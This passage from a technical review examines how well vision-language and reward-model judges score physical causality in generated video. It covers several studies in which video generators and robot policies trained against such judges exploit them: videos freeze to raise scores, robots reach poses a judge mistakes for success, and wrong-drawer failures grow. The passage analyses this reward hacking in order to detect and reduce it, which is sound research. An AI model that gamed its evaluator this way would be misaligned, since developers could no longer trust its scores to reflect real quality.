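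To check Gemini's sorting, people labeled 30 clearly causal and 30 clearly non-causal clips. Gemini's F1 score was 82.76%, which means it mislabeled ten of the 60. That is a fairly high error rate for clips chosen because they were clear. If Gemini made mistakes at the same rate on all the clips, and half of them were causal, the measured CCI would be about two thirds of its true size.

Sorting the clips with GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B gave similar overall rankings of the generators, with Kendall correlations of 0.67 to 0.69. But the overall ranking adds each generator's RSI rank to its CCI rank, and the RSI rank doesn't depend on the sorting, so agreement about causality alone could be weaker.

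*YoCausal* also asked 40 people which of two generated videos showed more plausible causes and effects. The resulting ranking of the 13 generators agreed with the overall *YoCausal* ranking on 65 of 78 pairs (a Kendall correlation of 0.667). The *YoCausal* ranking correlated about as strongly with the generators' parameter counts (0.658), so both rankings may partly reflect general quality.

A judge could have the same problem as the LTX models. It might spot reversed clips because it has learned how motion usually looks, with no special sensitivity to causes. A simple check would be to compare its accuracy on causal and non-causal clips.

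### Agreement higher than between people

In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable figures for a VLM judge. They had language-model agents write physics simulation code and rendered the results as videos. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 20 frames from each video against four criteria written for that task, including the order of events and how objects responded to contact. On 231 videos, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.713 with expert ratings. On 40 videos rated by several experts, the experts' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.607.

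This is evidence that a strong judge with specific criteria can do about as well as one human rater, but it doesn't show that the judge is better than people. With 40 videos, the 95% interval around 0.607 is roughly 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the judge's figure. The judge's score for each video was also averaged over five runs, which reduces its random error.

An ideal judge should correlate with one person's ratings more strongly than two people's ratings correlate with each other. In this study, the Pearson correlation between two people was 0.624. If each person's rating is the true score plus independent noise, an error-free judge would correlate with one person at $\sqrt{0.624}$, or 0.79. The actual judge's Pearson correlation was 0.730.

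The experts rated the same frames that the judge received. Neither could see an error that occurred between those frames, so such an error could not reduce their agreement. The videos also came from simulation code, which can produce large failures, such as an arch collapsing or a scarf flying off a slope. Videos that differ this much are easier to rank than rollouts from one video generator.

### Rubrics and judge-specific error categories

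Another way to improve judges is to break the overall rating into smaller questions. In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) write a checklist for each prompt before anyone sees a video. Some items cover what the prompt requires, such as a switch turning and a lamp lighting. Others describe visible signs of a physical error, including motion without a cause and processes that run in the wrong direction.

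The severity of a physical error caps the score out of five at 1 for fatal errors, 2 for errors in the central interaction, 3 for other major errors, and 4 for minor ones. Every major or worse error after the first subtracts a point, down to a minimum of 1. For example, a video in which a lamp lights before anyone turns its switch would score 2, because the error is in the central interaction. If the desk beneath the lamp also stayed dark, the score would drop to 1.

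The researchers used such checklists to label 3,788 videos and trained an open judge on the labels. They report that its judgments match people's more closely than those of earlier open judges do, and about as closely as those of Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison may favour the new judge somewhat, because the same AI agent labelled the training videos and filled in the checklists for the test videos before people verified them. If people tended to accept the agent's first answer, the human labels and the new judge would share some of the agent's errors.

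The best categories may differ from one judge to another. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked each of 16 VLMs to describe the physical errors it noticed in 200 videos. A language model grouped the descriptions into categories. The VLM then scored the videos on every category, and a regression compared those scores with human ratings. The language model dropped uninformative categories, merged those that the VLM scored almost identically, and added new ones for errors the VLM kept missing.

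Replacing four fixed categories, such as mechanics, with these personal categories raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.239 to 0.315 on 100 other videos. All 16 VLMs improved, though one gained only 0.012. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, rose from 0.346 to 0.484. The 16 improvements are not independent evidence because every VLM was tested on the same 100 videos.

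Even after this tuning, the average agreement was low. The researchers had also chosen equal numbers of videos at each of the five human rating levels, which made the videos easier for a judge to tell apart than a typical group of rollouts would be.

A checklist can also direct the judge to the right moment. In *VGI-Bench*, the judge first checks the video against a list of rules at four frames per second, then examines suspicious intervals at eight. The first pass has an 80% chance of including a frame from the cup's 0.2-second error, and the second is certain to include one if the judge flags that interval. But a single frame of a slightly displaced cup may not look suspicious enough to be flagged.

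### High scores for doing very little

A generator can avoid physical errors by showing very few physical events, and in some studies people rate such videos highly. Milkey and colleagues asked annotators to rate only the visible physics, separately from whether the robot completed its task. On the prompts with hidden properties, MAGI had the highest average plausibility rating of the four generators, 3.10 out of 4, but its robots often stood nearly still and completed the task in only 2 of 30 videos. Across all four generators, people rated 47 videos as plausible. Of these, 34 did not reflect the property in the prompt, and 21 of those 34 came from MAGI.

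A judge that reproduced these plausibility ratings perfectly would still be easy to hack, because a video generator could raise its score by freezing the robot. The better question in *PhysicsLENS* includes an instruction to disregard the amount of motion. This is sensible for matching the human ratings, but if a developer used the VLM's answer as the only reward, it would not penalize a lack of motion.

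Exact measurements can have the same weakness. In one *WorldSolver* task, air was supposed to spin a turbine and leave a spiral of smoke. One simulation barely moved but received a perfect physics score, because the forces and changes in momentum were both close to zero and therefore balanced. The visual judge penalised the missing motion.

*Diagnosing Under-Development of Irreversible Processes in Video Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with melting, rusting and other one-way changes. It tested a metric that counts how often a clip moves back towards its first frame. Real time-lapse footage scored worse (0.29) than clips from six generators (0.11 to 0.18) because the generated clips hardly changed.

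A measure of progress in the right direction separated real footage from generated clips much better. Its average correlation with time was 0.40 for real footage and between −0.12 and 0.16 for seven generators. Nine annotators, who didn't know where the clips came from, rated how far each process advanced on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave real footage 2.75 on average and generated clips 0.99. The study's metrics used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, so the study didn't test whether VLM judges accept a change that starts but never finishes.

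A still video can have plausible physics without showing the requested event, so evaluations usually require both. *VGI-Bench* multiplies a score for completing the task by a score for following the rules, so a still video that breaks no rules gets a low score. Chen and colleagues count a video as successful only if it scores at least 4 out of 5 on both the prompt and the physics. The strongest generator they tested, Seedance 2.5, met this threshold for 44% of videos.

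### Agreement after optimisation

These comparisons mostly use videos from generators that weren't trained on the judge, so they measure how well it ranks mistakes that generators already make. The mistakes that training later reinforces may be too rare to appear in the test set, like the frozen clips in the earlier example.

Six of the ten generators in the *PhyRubric* benchmark were absent from the judge's training data, so the benchmark tests the judge on unfamiliar generators. This only partly tests whether the judge would stay accurate when used for training. Unfamiliar generators differ from familiar ones in ways unrelated to the judge, whereas a generator trained on the judge's scores changes in whatever direction raises them.

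*Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* applies a mild form of such optimisation by fine-tuning Wan 2.1 on clips that either experts or its automated evaluator had accepted. With ordinary sampling, the VLM's average score rose from 3.15 to 3.28 and its causality score from 2.86 to 3.05. A separate judge's score for physical common sense barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.57. The correlation of 0.49 for causality came from clips made before the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether people would see the same improvement.

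Xu and colleagues tested how optimisation affects a score that otherwise tracks physical change well. They generated sequences of images in which a process such as rusting advanced by known amounts, and a CLIP-based score tracked the true progress with a median rank correlation of about 0.84. They then adjusted generated images to raise a score of this kind. The score reached its target, but a separate physical measurement didn't change and the object stayed visibly in the wrong state, so the score no longer tracked the process. The experiment optimised individual images rather than training a generator, and CLIP is much simpler than a current VLM judge.

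## Training runs against a single judge

When researchers train a video generator on one judge, they most often find that the videos stop moving. The score rises and single frames often still look fine, but the action in the prompt shrinks or disappears. The video experiments in this section measured movement and image quality, and two also used automated physics scores, but none counted how often an effect came before its cause. They are therefore good evidence about how quickly a judge's score can stop tracking quality, but much weaker evidence about causal errors.

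### A frozen judge and a generator that stopped moving

In September 2026, Su and colleagues published a detailed record of such a run. Their generator was Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open model. Their judge used features from the generator's own network to give the generator's partly denoised latents a score between 0 and 1, so clips did not have to be decoded into pixels. The researchers trained this judge on pairs of videos with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of prompting a VLM. They then froze it and used its gradient to update the generator. The judge learned general preferences, so its training did not single out temporal order.

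With no restraint on the generator, the run failed almost at once. The score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed a grid pattern by update 24, and had collapsed by update 100. The researchers then added an "anchor", the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos, which slowed the damage:

| Step | Judge's score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
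|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips with substantial motion, so these figures correspond to 49, 39 and 20 of the 72 clips. Imaging quality fell by less than four points, so someone checking single frames would have noticed little.

Subject consistency measures how similar the main subject looks from frame to frame. It rose because the subject of a still picture looks the same in every frame. In other runs from the same study, still clips averaged 0.98 on this measure and moving clips 0.90 to 0.95. A developer who used subject consistency as an independent check would have concluded that the training was going well.

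The paper gives two different results for training on a frozen judge at step 500. In the table above, the generator has lost motion but kept its image quality. In the paper's ablation results, imaging quality has dropped to 60.01 while dynamic degree, at 67.06, has hardly changed. The 67.06 may be a misprint, since no whole number of clips out of 72 gives that percentage and the appendix lists 68.1. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two results. They probably come from two runs with different settings, and both runs were probably anchored, since the unanchored one had collapsed by step 100. If there were two runs, one generator lost motion and the other lost image quality after training on similar judges, so a developer who tracked only one of these could miss the damage.

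The size of the reward gain is also uncertain. A plot of the anchored training reward shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the table.

### Had the generator left the judge's training data?

Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator moving into a region where the judge had no training examples. To test this, they scored 256 real and 256 generated latents at each checkpoint. The average score for real videos stayed near 0.55, while the average for generated ones rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The generated clips also bunched together in the features the judge reads. The distance between neighbouring generated clips fell from 1.16 times the distance between neighbouring real clips at the start to 0.74 times by step 1,000. In a larger sample from a run with a frozen judge, only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other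 group, so real and generated clips had almost completely separated.

The bunching is the best evidence here because the researchers measured it both before and after training. They give no figure from before training for the 1.3%, so some of that separation may have existed from the start. Before training, the judge already scored generated clips 0.12 higher than real ones, and training roughly doubled the gap. So the judge had this flaw before the shift, and the shift made it worse.

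The judge takes features from the network being trained, so its score for the same video can change even when its own weights are frozen. Scores for real videos stayed steady, which suggests that this effect was small.

The researchers also built a judge on each of four layers of the generator and counted the updates before dynamic degree fell below 30. The most accurate judge, which matched 76.4% of held-out preferences, lasted 850 updates, and the next, at 74.1%, lasted 510. But the judge with 71.6% accuracy lasted only 290, fewer than the 420 for the one with 68.2%. Accuracy before training only roughly predicted how long a judge would last, and even the best judge failed within a fairly short run.

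### Refitting the judge during training

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the judge on whatever the generator currently produces. Before each generator update, the judge takes about ten training steps on fresh rollouts. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)})\big] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)})\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the judge's raw score, $\hat{x}$ a generated clip, $x^+$ a preferred real video for the same prompt and $x^-$ a less preferred one. The first term trains the judge to score good real videos above generated ones. With that term alone, the judge could succeed by spotting any trace of artificial origin. The second term makes it rank real videos by quality as well.

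The generator then takes one step on

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat{x}))\big] + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-e^{-\|z(\hat{x})-z(x^+)\|^2/2\sigma^2}\big] + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{FM}.$$

The first term drops to zero once the generated clip scores as high as the real one, so raising the score further does not reduce it. The second pulls the generated clip's features $z$ towards those of the real video, and $\sigma$ sets how close they must be for the pull to take effect. The third is the flow-matching anchor.

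Refitting the judge did not by itself prevent the collapse. In one version, the generator was trained toward a fixed target score of 0.9 while the judge kept retraining. The generated clips still lost most of their motion, and dynamic degree fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750. The refitted judge barely separated real clips from generated ones and scored both around 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the loss kept pushing it at every step. This result weakens the explanation that the judge fails only because it lacks recent examples.

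The next table compares versions that start from the same checkpoint. The last column is the mean of six VBench measures: the three shown plus background consistency, smoothness and aesthetic quality. All the means except the first and last are calculated from the scores in the appendix.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
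| Fixed target score | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 79.1 |
| Target set by the real clip | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| The same, with $\lambda_k = 0.05$ | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, with $\lambda_k = 0.03$ | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
| CoRe, as reported in the main results | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |

Using the real clip to set the target preserved motion, partly because the reward term was zero on 44% of steps, so the generator was optimised less. The feature term then added motion. Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator copying the movement of the real video for the same prompt, so the gain comes more from the example videos than from the judge.

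The final row matches none of the runs in the appendix, which is meant to list them all. The two listed runs of the complete method do no better on average than the untrained generator. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy between these runs and its headline improvement, which includes a rise in the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92.

CoRe's stability is also less well tested than the step count suggests, because the count includes 300 steps that trained only the judge. By step 600, the generator had received 200 to 300 updates. The version with a fixed target and the same learning rate still had a dynamic degree of 77.78 after 200 updates and collapsed later. A longer CoRe run would show whether the method prevents the collapse or postpones it. On VBench-2.0, CoRe's physics score rose from 60.0 to 61.0. The study includes no human ratings.

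### The same collapse with judges of finished videos

Judges that score decoded videos can lead to the same result. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, trained the same small generator on HPSv3, an image judge that scores frames one at a time. The reward was the average of the best-scoring 30% of frames. A clip could therefore earn full marks for a few attractive frames, in any order. They tried three training algorithms, and the one that raised the reward most left the least motion:

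| Generator | HPSv3 (the reward) | Dynamic degree | VideoReward's motion-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | +0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | +0.47 |

The judge in the last column was not used in this training, but it did not work as an independent check. It gave its highest motion-quality score to the generator whose videos hardly moved. A second held-out judge, VisionReward, also rated this generator far above the untrained one (5.11 against 1.26). When Fu and colleagues trained directly on VideoReward's motion-quality score instead, that score rose and dynamic degree again fell.

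A controlled test by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, helps to explain this. They studied models that edit existing footage, for example by changing someone's clothes while the person keeps walking. They made three slowed versions of each edited clip. One showed every second frame twice, one showed every fourth frame four times, and one was frozen on the first frame. VideoReward's motion-quality score was highest for one of the slowed versions in 98% of cases, but people preferred the unslowed clip to even the least slowed version in 96% of votes.

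VideoReward's overall score ranked a slowed version first in 76% of cases. Three of the four candidates were slowed, so random choice would give 75%, and the score therefore showed little bias towards stillness. VideoScore, an earlier reward model, was also close to chance at 80%, and it rated the original above the frozen clip exactly half the time.

Motion fell when Li and colleagues fine-tuned two editing models on VideoScore, even though the judge neither rewarded nor penalized motion. The drop was 21% in one model and 42% in the other, though the second result rests on only eight source videos. Stillness may make other rewarded qualities, such as clean frames, easier to achieve. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss, which fits the theory that training can exploit flaws in a judge that selection from a fixed generator rarely reaches.

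In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only which frames the judge scored. Their generator produces a video in successive chunks, and ImageReward, another judge of single images, supplied the reward. Scoring randomly chosen frames lowered the motion measure by more than ten points compared with scoring only the last frame. The researchers think this is because ImageReward favours texture and prompt matching within a frame, so applying it throughout a clip encourages a static picture. Scoring only the last frame leaves the earlier ones freer to change, but it gives the judge no information about how the clip reached that frame.

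Zhang and colleagues also saw motion decline during distillation, in which a fast generator learns to imitate a slower one. The judge therefore isn't always the cause when motion drops during post-training, and researchers need a comparison run without the judge to tell whether it is.

### More motion is not better motion

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to add videos from stronger generators to the training. They collected 9,588 clips from generators including Kling, Seedance and Veo 3.1, with four clips for each of 2,397 prompts. In the main experiment, one training group in six used these prompts, and each such group contained four outside clips and four fresh rollouts. The judge's scores weighted the updates from the rollouts, while the generator learned to reproduce the outside clips through ordinary flow matching.

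For a noisy latent $x_t$, the best prediction under this combined loss is a weighted average of what the two sources would teach separately. The outside clips' weight is

$$w = \frac{\delta\,p_{\text{out}}(x_t)}{(1-\delta)\,p_{\text{gen}}(x_t) + \delta\,p_{\text{out}}(x_t)},$$

where $\delta$ is their share of the group, and $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probability densities of $x_t$ under the outside clips and the generator's own. With half the group from outside, the two sources count equally wherever the densities are equal. The outside clips count for more in regions that the generator seldom visits. The formula describes an ideal predictor, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network gets there.

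Dynamic degree recovered from 4.86 to 44.41, close to the untrained generator's 48.61, and HPSv3 fell only from 8.10 to 7.32. Using the outside clips in half of the groups restored dynamic degree fully, to 48.68, but HPSv3 dropped to 6.68 and VisionReward dropped from 5.08 to 3.97. With two outside clips per group instead of four, dynamic degree was 31.41 and HPSv3 was 7.60. The developer has to choose how much HPSv3 and VisionReward to give up for a higher dynamic degree, and the judge's score can't show which balance people would prefer.

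A different way of adding the same clips gave the highest dynamic degree of all, 58.26. But Fu and colleagues note that a character's body deforms in one of the resulting videos, which shows a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball. Dynamic degree measures how far pixels appear to move between frames, so this kind of deformation can raise the score. The researchers warn that a higher dynamic degree alone doesn't establish better motion.

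Li and colleagues had the same problem when they built a judge that responds to motion. They gave it the differences between successive frames as an extra input and trained it to prefer original clips to slowed ones. It recognised the mildest slowing 100% of the time with the extra input, but only 47% without it. A judge trained only on slowed clips couldn't distinguish real movement from random jitter, so they added jittered clips as further bad examples. Fine-tuning on the finished judge increased motion by only 1% and 9% in the two editing models. Neither this judge nor the outside clips address causality directly, since a cup that slides before the hand arrives moves as much as one that slides afterwards.

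### A frozen VLM that held up better

The main contrary case is *Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2026), which trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on a general VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training the judge further. A language model splits each prompt into separate requirements, and the VLM answers yes or no on whether the video meets each one. For physics and image quality, the VLM also receives ten frames from a real video with the same caption, next to ten from the generated one. The training loss measures how far the VLM's answers are from the desired ones. Its gradient passes back through the VLM, the video decoder and the last three denoising steps.

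The physics prompt has the VLM check for missing collisions, teleporting, time reversals and objects that deform without cause. This is closer to judging temporal causality than what the other judges in this section do, but the VLM gives one yes-or-no answer for each broad category of fault.

Wang and colleagues put two other judges, the image model PickScore and VideoReward, into the same training framework. After about 4,000 updates, the generators trained with these judges produced severe artefacts, while the one trained with the VLM produced only minor ones. The ability to follow complex prompts improved at first with both VideoReward and the VLM, then dropped sharply with VideoReward and levelled off with the VLM. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a VLM into a reward model narrows its understanding and leaves it relying on shortcuts. That is plausible, but the VLM version also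 had real videos for comparison, more specific questions and a larger judge than VideoReward, and any of these might explain its advantage.

The frozen VLM could still be hacked. When Wang and colleagues left out the image-quality questions, the generator washed out detail, apparently because a vague picture gives the judge less to object to. They compared different sets of questions after 2,000 updates:

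| Questions to the VLM | Physics | Common sense | Human fidelity | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 48.40 | 55.52 | 80.65 | 60.87 |
| Prompt only | 55.64 | 53.80 | 74.88 | 60.35 |
| Prompt and physics | 55.78 | 60.12 | 75.57 | 57.15 |
| Prompt and image quality | 54.65 | 55.81 | 79.02 | 61.67 |
| All three | 56.85 | 56.96 | 80.51 | 60.64 |

The first three scores come from VBench-2.0. Most of the improvement in the physics score occurred without any physics questions. Adding physics questions to the prompt questions raised that score by 0.14 points, and adding them to the prompt and image-quality questions together raised it by 2.2 points. The physics questions had their clearest effect on the common-sense score, which rose by 6.3 points without image-quality questions but by only 1.2 with them.

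The material score, part of the physics total, rose from 36.2 to 75.8 in the full version. But it also reached 66.7 with PickScore, which evaluates one frame at a time, so a large gain on this measure evidently doesn't require a judge that can assess how events unfold.

Motion rationality, the reported score closest to causality, rose from 37.4 to 40.2. All the published values for this measure are consistent with a test of 174 clips. If the test was that size, the gain amounts to five clips, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

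This run lasted 4,000 updates, compared with 1,000 for Su and colleagues' collapsed runs, and its learning rate was five times theirs, so stopping early doesn't fully explain its relative stability. But comparing different methods by number of updates is unreliable, because the damage depends on how far the generator moves from its starting point, and neither study reports that distance. The comparison within Wang and colleagues' own framework is more convincing, since the other judges failed there under the same settings.

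The tests are less comparable because Wang and colleagues don't report dynamic degree, the measure that exposed the collapse elsewhere. They report motion smoothness, which rose slightly, but it also tends to rise when videos freeze. The study has no human ratings, and its pairwise comparisons use VideoReward, whose motion-quality score favours still clips. The score for requested camera movements rose from 20.7 to 24.7, which is some evidence against a freeze.

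### What the video runs measured

| Study | Judge used as the reward | Measure of movement | Nearest measure to causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Preference model reading latents | Dynamic degree | VBench-2.0 physics total, for CoRe only |
| Fu and colleagues | HPSv3; VideoReward's motion score | Dynamic degree | None |
| Li and colleagues | VideoScore; their motion-aware judge | Size of pixel movement | None |
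| Zhang and colleagues | ImageReward | Motion degree | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Camera movement, smoothness | VBench-2.0 physics and motion rationality |

The last column lists automated scores, none of which measures how often effects are reversed or premature. Motion collapse could even reduce the number of these errors, because a still clip contains none.

*EasyTune* (2026), a paper from the neighbouring field of generating human body movements from text, describes an order error that can occur when training continues after the reward has converged. The prompt asks for a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward, but the model generates a person who moves forward while squatting. Both actions are present, so a judge that mainly checks for their presence could give a high score. *EasyTune* does not report how often this error occurs, but it recommends early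 stopping and a penalty on distance from the original model.

### Robots, where a simulator records the truth

Robot experiments can compare a judge's verdicts with what happened, because a simulator records outcomes such as whether a drawer opened. Video researchers have no such record and have to ask people or another model whether a clip is good. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on a vision-language model's verdicts earned more and more reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it.

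*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, March 2026) compared judges on 40 robot tasks. Each robot began with random actions, and its only reward was a judge's running estimate of its progress. Robots reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a judge that the researchers trained for this purpose from Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers plotted each trained robot's judged progress against its true success. Under GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures showed high judged progress but little or no success. The robots had found positions that the judge wrongly scored as progress, such as a gripper close enough to an object to look as if it were holding it. Under SOLE-R1, most failures showed low judged progress and low success, so the robot learned nothing useful but the judge didn't overrate it. In a hand review of 100 rollouts, imagined success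 was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures, 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 9% of SOLE-R1's.

SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief contact or change of state. Some of these events fell between the moments the judge sampled. The same weakness would make a judge miss the early-moving cup.

A video judge's training data also affect how easily it can be exploited. Schroeder and colleagues trained their judge to recognise failure using reversed stretches of video and actual failed attempts from a simulator. When they kept the reversals but removed the actual failures, robots exploited the judge much more. Shuffled or reversed clips may likewise be a poor substitute for the mistakes a video generator makes during training.

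A rising success rate doesn't rule out hacking either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, so the judge was responsible for most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on true success.

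Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. Its AUC was 0.54, hardly better than guessing, at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

The effect follows from how reward training with a KL penalty works. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the initial probability of an outcome, $r(x)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy is

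$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The robot started with 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. Suppose the judge gives successes and wrong-drawer failures the same score, which is higher than the score for other failures by $\beta$. The weights of the first two then grow by a factor of 2.72. After rescaling, successes rise to 30.4% and wrong-drawer failures to 24.9%, while other failures fall to 44.7%. An error can become more common in this way even if the judge scores correct behaviour somewhat higher, as long as the error scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

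Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only rollouts from the untrained policy, and its predictions held in all nine of their studies. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of such errors from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not amplify them in the other two.

A video developer could do something similar before training. People would mark the clips in which something moves before its cause, and the developer would compare the judge's scores for those clips with its scores for other rollouts of the same prompts. If the faulty clips score above the average for their prompt, perhaps because they contain more of the requested action, training is likely to make them more common, even while people's overall ratings improve.

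## Training runs with combined rewards or measured physics

A video generator trained on one judge often scores higher while getting worse at something the judge doesn't measure, usually movement. To prevent this, some developers add more judges or make a judge harder to exploit, while others measure the physics of a clip directly. The most convincing result comes from adding a judge of small, local faults. Experts found faults in fewer of the resulting clips, and the amount of motion hardly changed. None of the experiments counted how often an effect came before its cause.

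### Adding scores together

The simplest way to combine judges is to add their scores with fixed weights. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, November 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. First, the generator raises whichever score is easiest to raise, even if another falls. For instance, it might add flicker or camera shake because a motion score counts both as movement. The second problem, which the researchers call saturation, is that as training continues, the rollouts for a prompt get nearly equal values on some scores, so those scores no longer show which rollout is better.

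The paper trains Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on the three scores from VideoReward, which it calls VideoAlign. The last column of the table is an aesthetic score that was not part of the reward.

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| Fixed weights | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

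With fixed weights, visual quality fell while the other two components rose. TaRoS, the researchers' alternative, sets new weights for every group of rollouts. Component $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}}, \qquad g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(\mathbf r_j) - S(\mathbf r_{j+1})\big],$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the group's average score on that component, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, $h$ is a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid, and $\beta$ is a constant. $S$ measures how unequal the group's scores are. For $G$ rollouts,

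$$S(\mathbf r) = \frac{\sqrt G - \|\mathbf r\|_1/\|\mathbf r\|_2}{\sqrt G - 1},$$

which is 0 when all the scores are equal. The components have a fixed order that starts with visual quality, and the last one has nothing subtracted from its $S$.

Suppose four rollouts score 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 on visual quality, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on motion. Visual quality has saturated, so its weight should drop. With an ordinary sigmoid, the paper's threshold of 0.75 and $\beta = 0.3$, the weights are 49.9% for visual quality and 50.1% for motion, because the high average on visual quality raises its weight about as much as the lack of spread lowers it. A much steeper $h$ would move the weights further, but in this example towards the saturated component. Saturation does little harm here anyway, because a difference of 0.01 in visual quality barely affects a sum in which motion varies by 0.6.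 It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mechanism the paper describes.

The benefit is also modest. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, the total VBench score rose from 79.58 before training to 79.72 with fixed weights and 80.56 with TaRoS. In a separate study, 65 raters preferred the motion in TaRoS clips 47.6% of the time and in the original generator's clips 18.9% of the time. This is good evidence that training helped, but the raters didn't compare TaRoS with fixed weights. The individual VBench results leave out dynamic degree. Li and colleagues write that TaRoS reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

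### Six rewards, including one for movement

Developers can also reward motion directly. In July 2026, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, presented LingBot-Video, a generator meant for robotics, which they trained with GRPO on six rewards:

| Reward | How the system computes it |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3, an image judge, scores the frames |
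| Text alignment | A VLM checks each action in the part of the clip where the caption places it |
| Dynamic degree | A VLM rates the amount of motion from 1 to 5 |
| Motion coherence | A model estimates whether the motion runs at natural speed |
| Human motion | A fine-tuned VLM scores distorted faces, hands and limbs |
| Physical plausibility | A VLM checks movement, object permanence, materials and task completion |

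Ma and colleagues added the dynamic-degree reward because generators tend to produce static clips. They used a VLM instead of optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel appears to move, so that the reward would reflect what the subject does. The motion-coherence reward penalises slow motion.

The physical-plausibility reward includes a check that objects stay still, or keep moving, unless a plausible outside force acts on them. The cup that slides before the hand arrives breaks this rule. But the VLM sees only sampled frames, and the rule is one of four parts of this reward, which is itself one of six. If the six rewards were weighted equally, and the four parts were too, the rule would make up about 4% of the total.

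Before adding the six rewards, the system normalises each one within the group of rollouts. This prevents a reward with a wide scale from dominating, but it also makes small differences within a group count as much as large ones. In an invented example, three rollouts get 2 out of 5 for motion and one gets 3. The system converts these scores to 0.25 and 0.50.

| Rollout | Physics | Motion | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each reward |
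|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 | +0.76 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.39 |

Rollout 4 has the worst physics, but one extra point for motion is enough for training to reinforce it. With a plain sum, it would fall below the group's average of 0.91 and training would discourage it. Near-ties can therefore do more harm when a system normalises each reward separately than when it uses the plain sum that Li and colleagues set out to fix.

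To reduce reward hacking, Ma and colleagues also train the generator without a judge, moving its predictions towards a real clip and away from its own clip for the same prompt. This leaves no score to exploit, but the generator may learn any difference between real and generated footage, including differences unrelated to physics.

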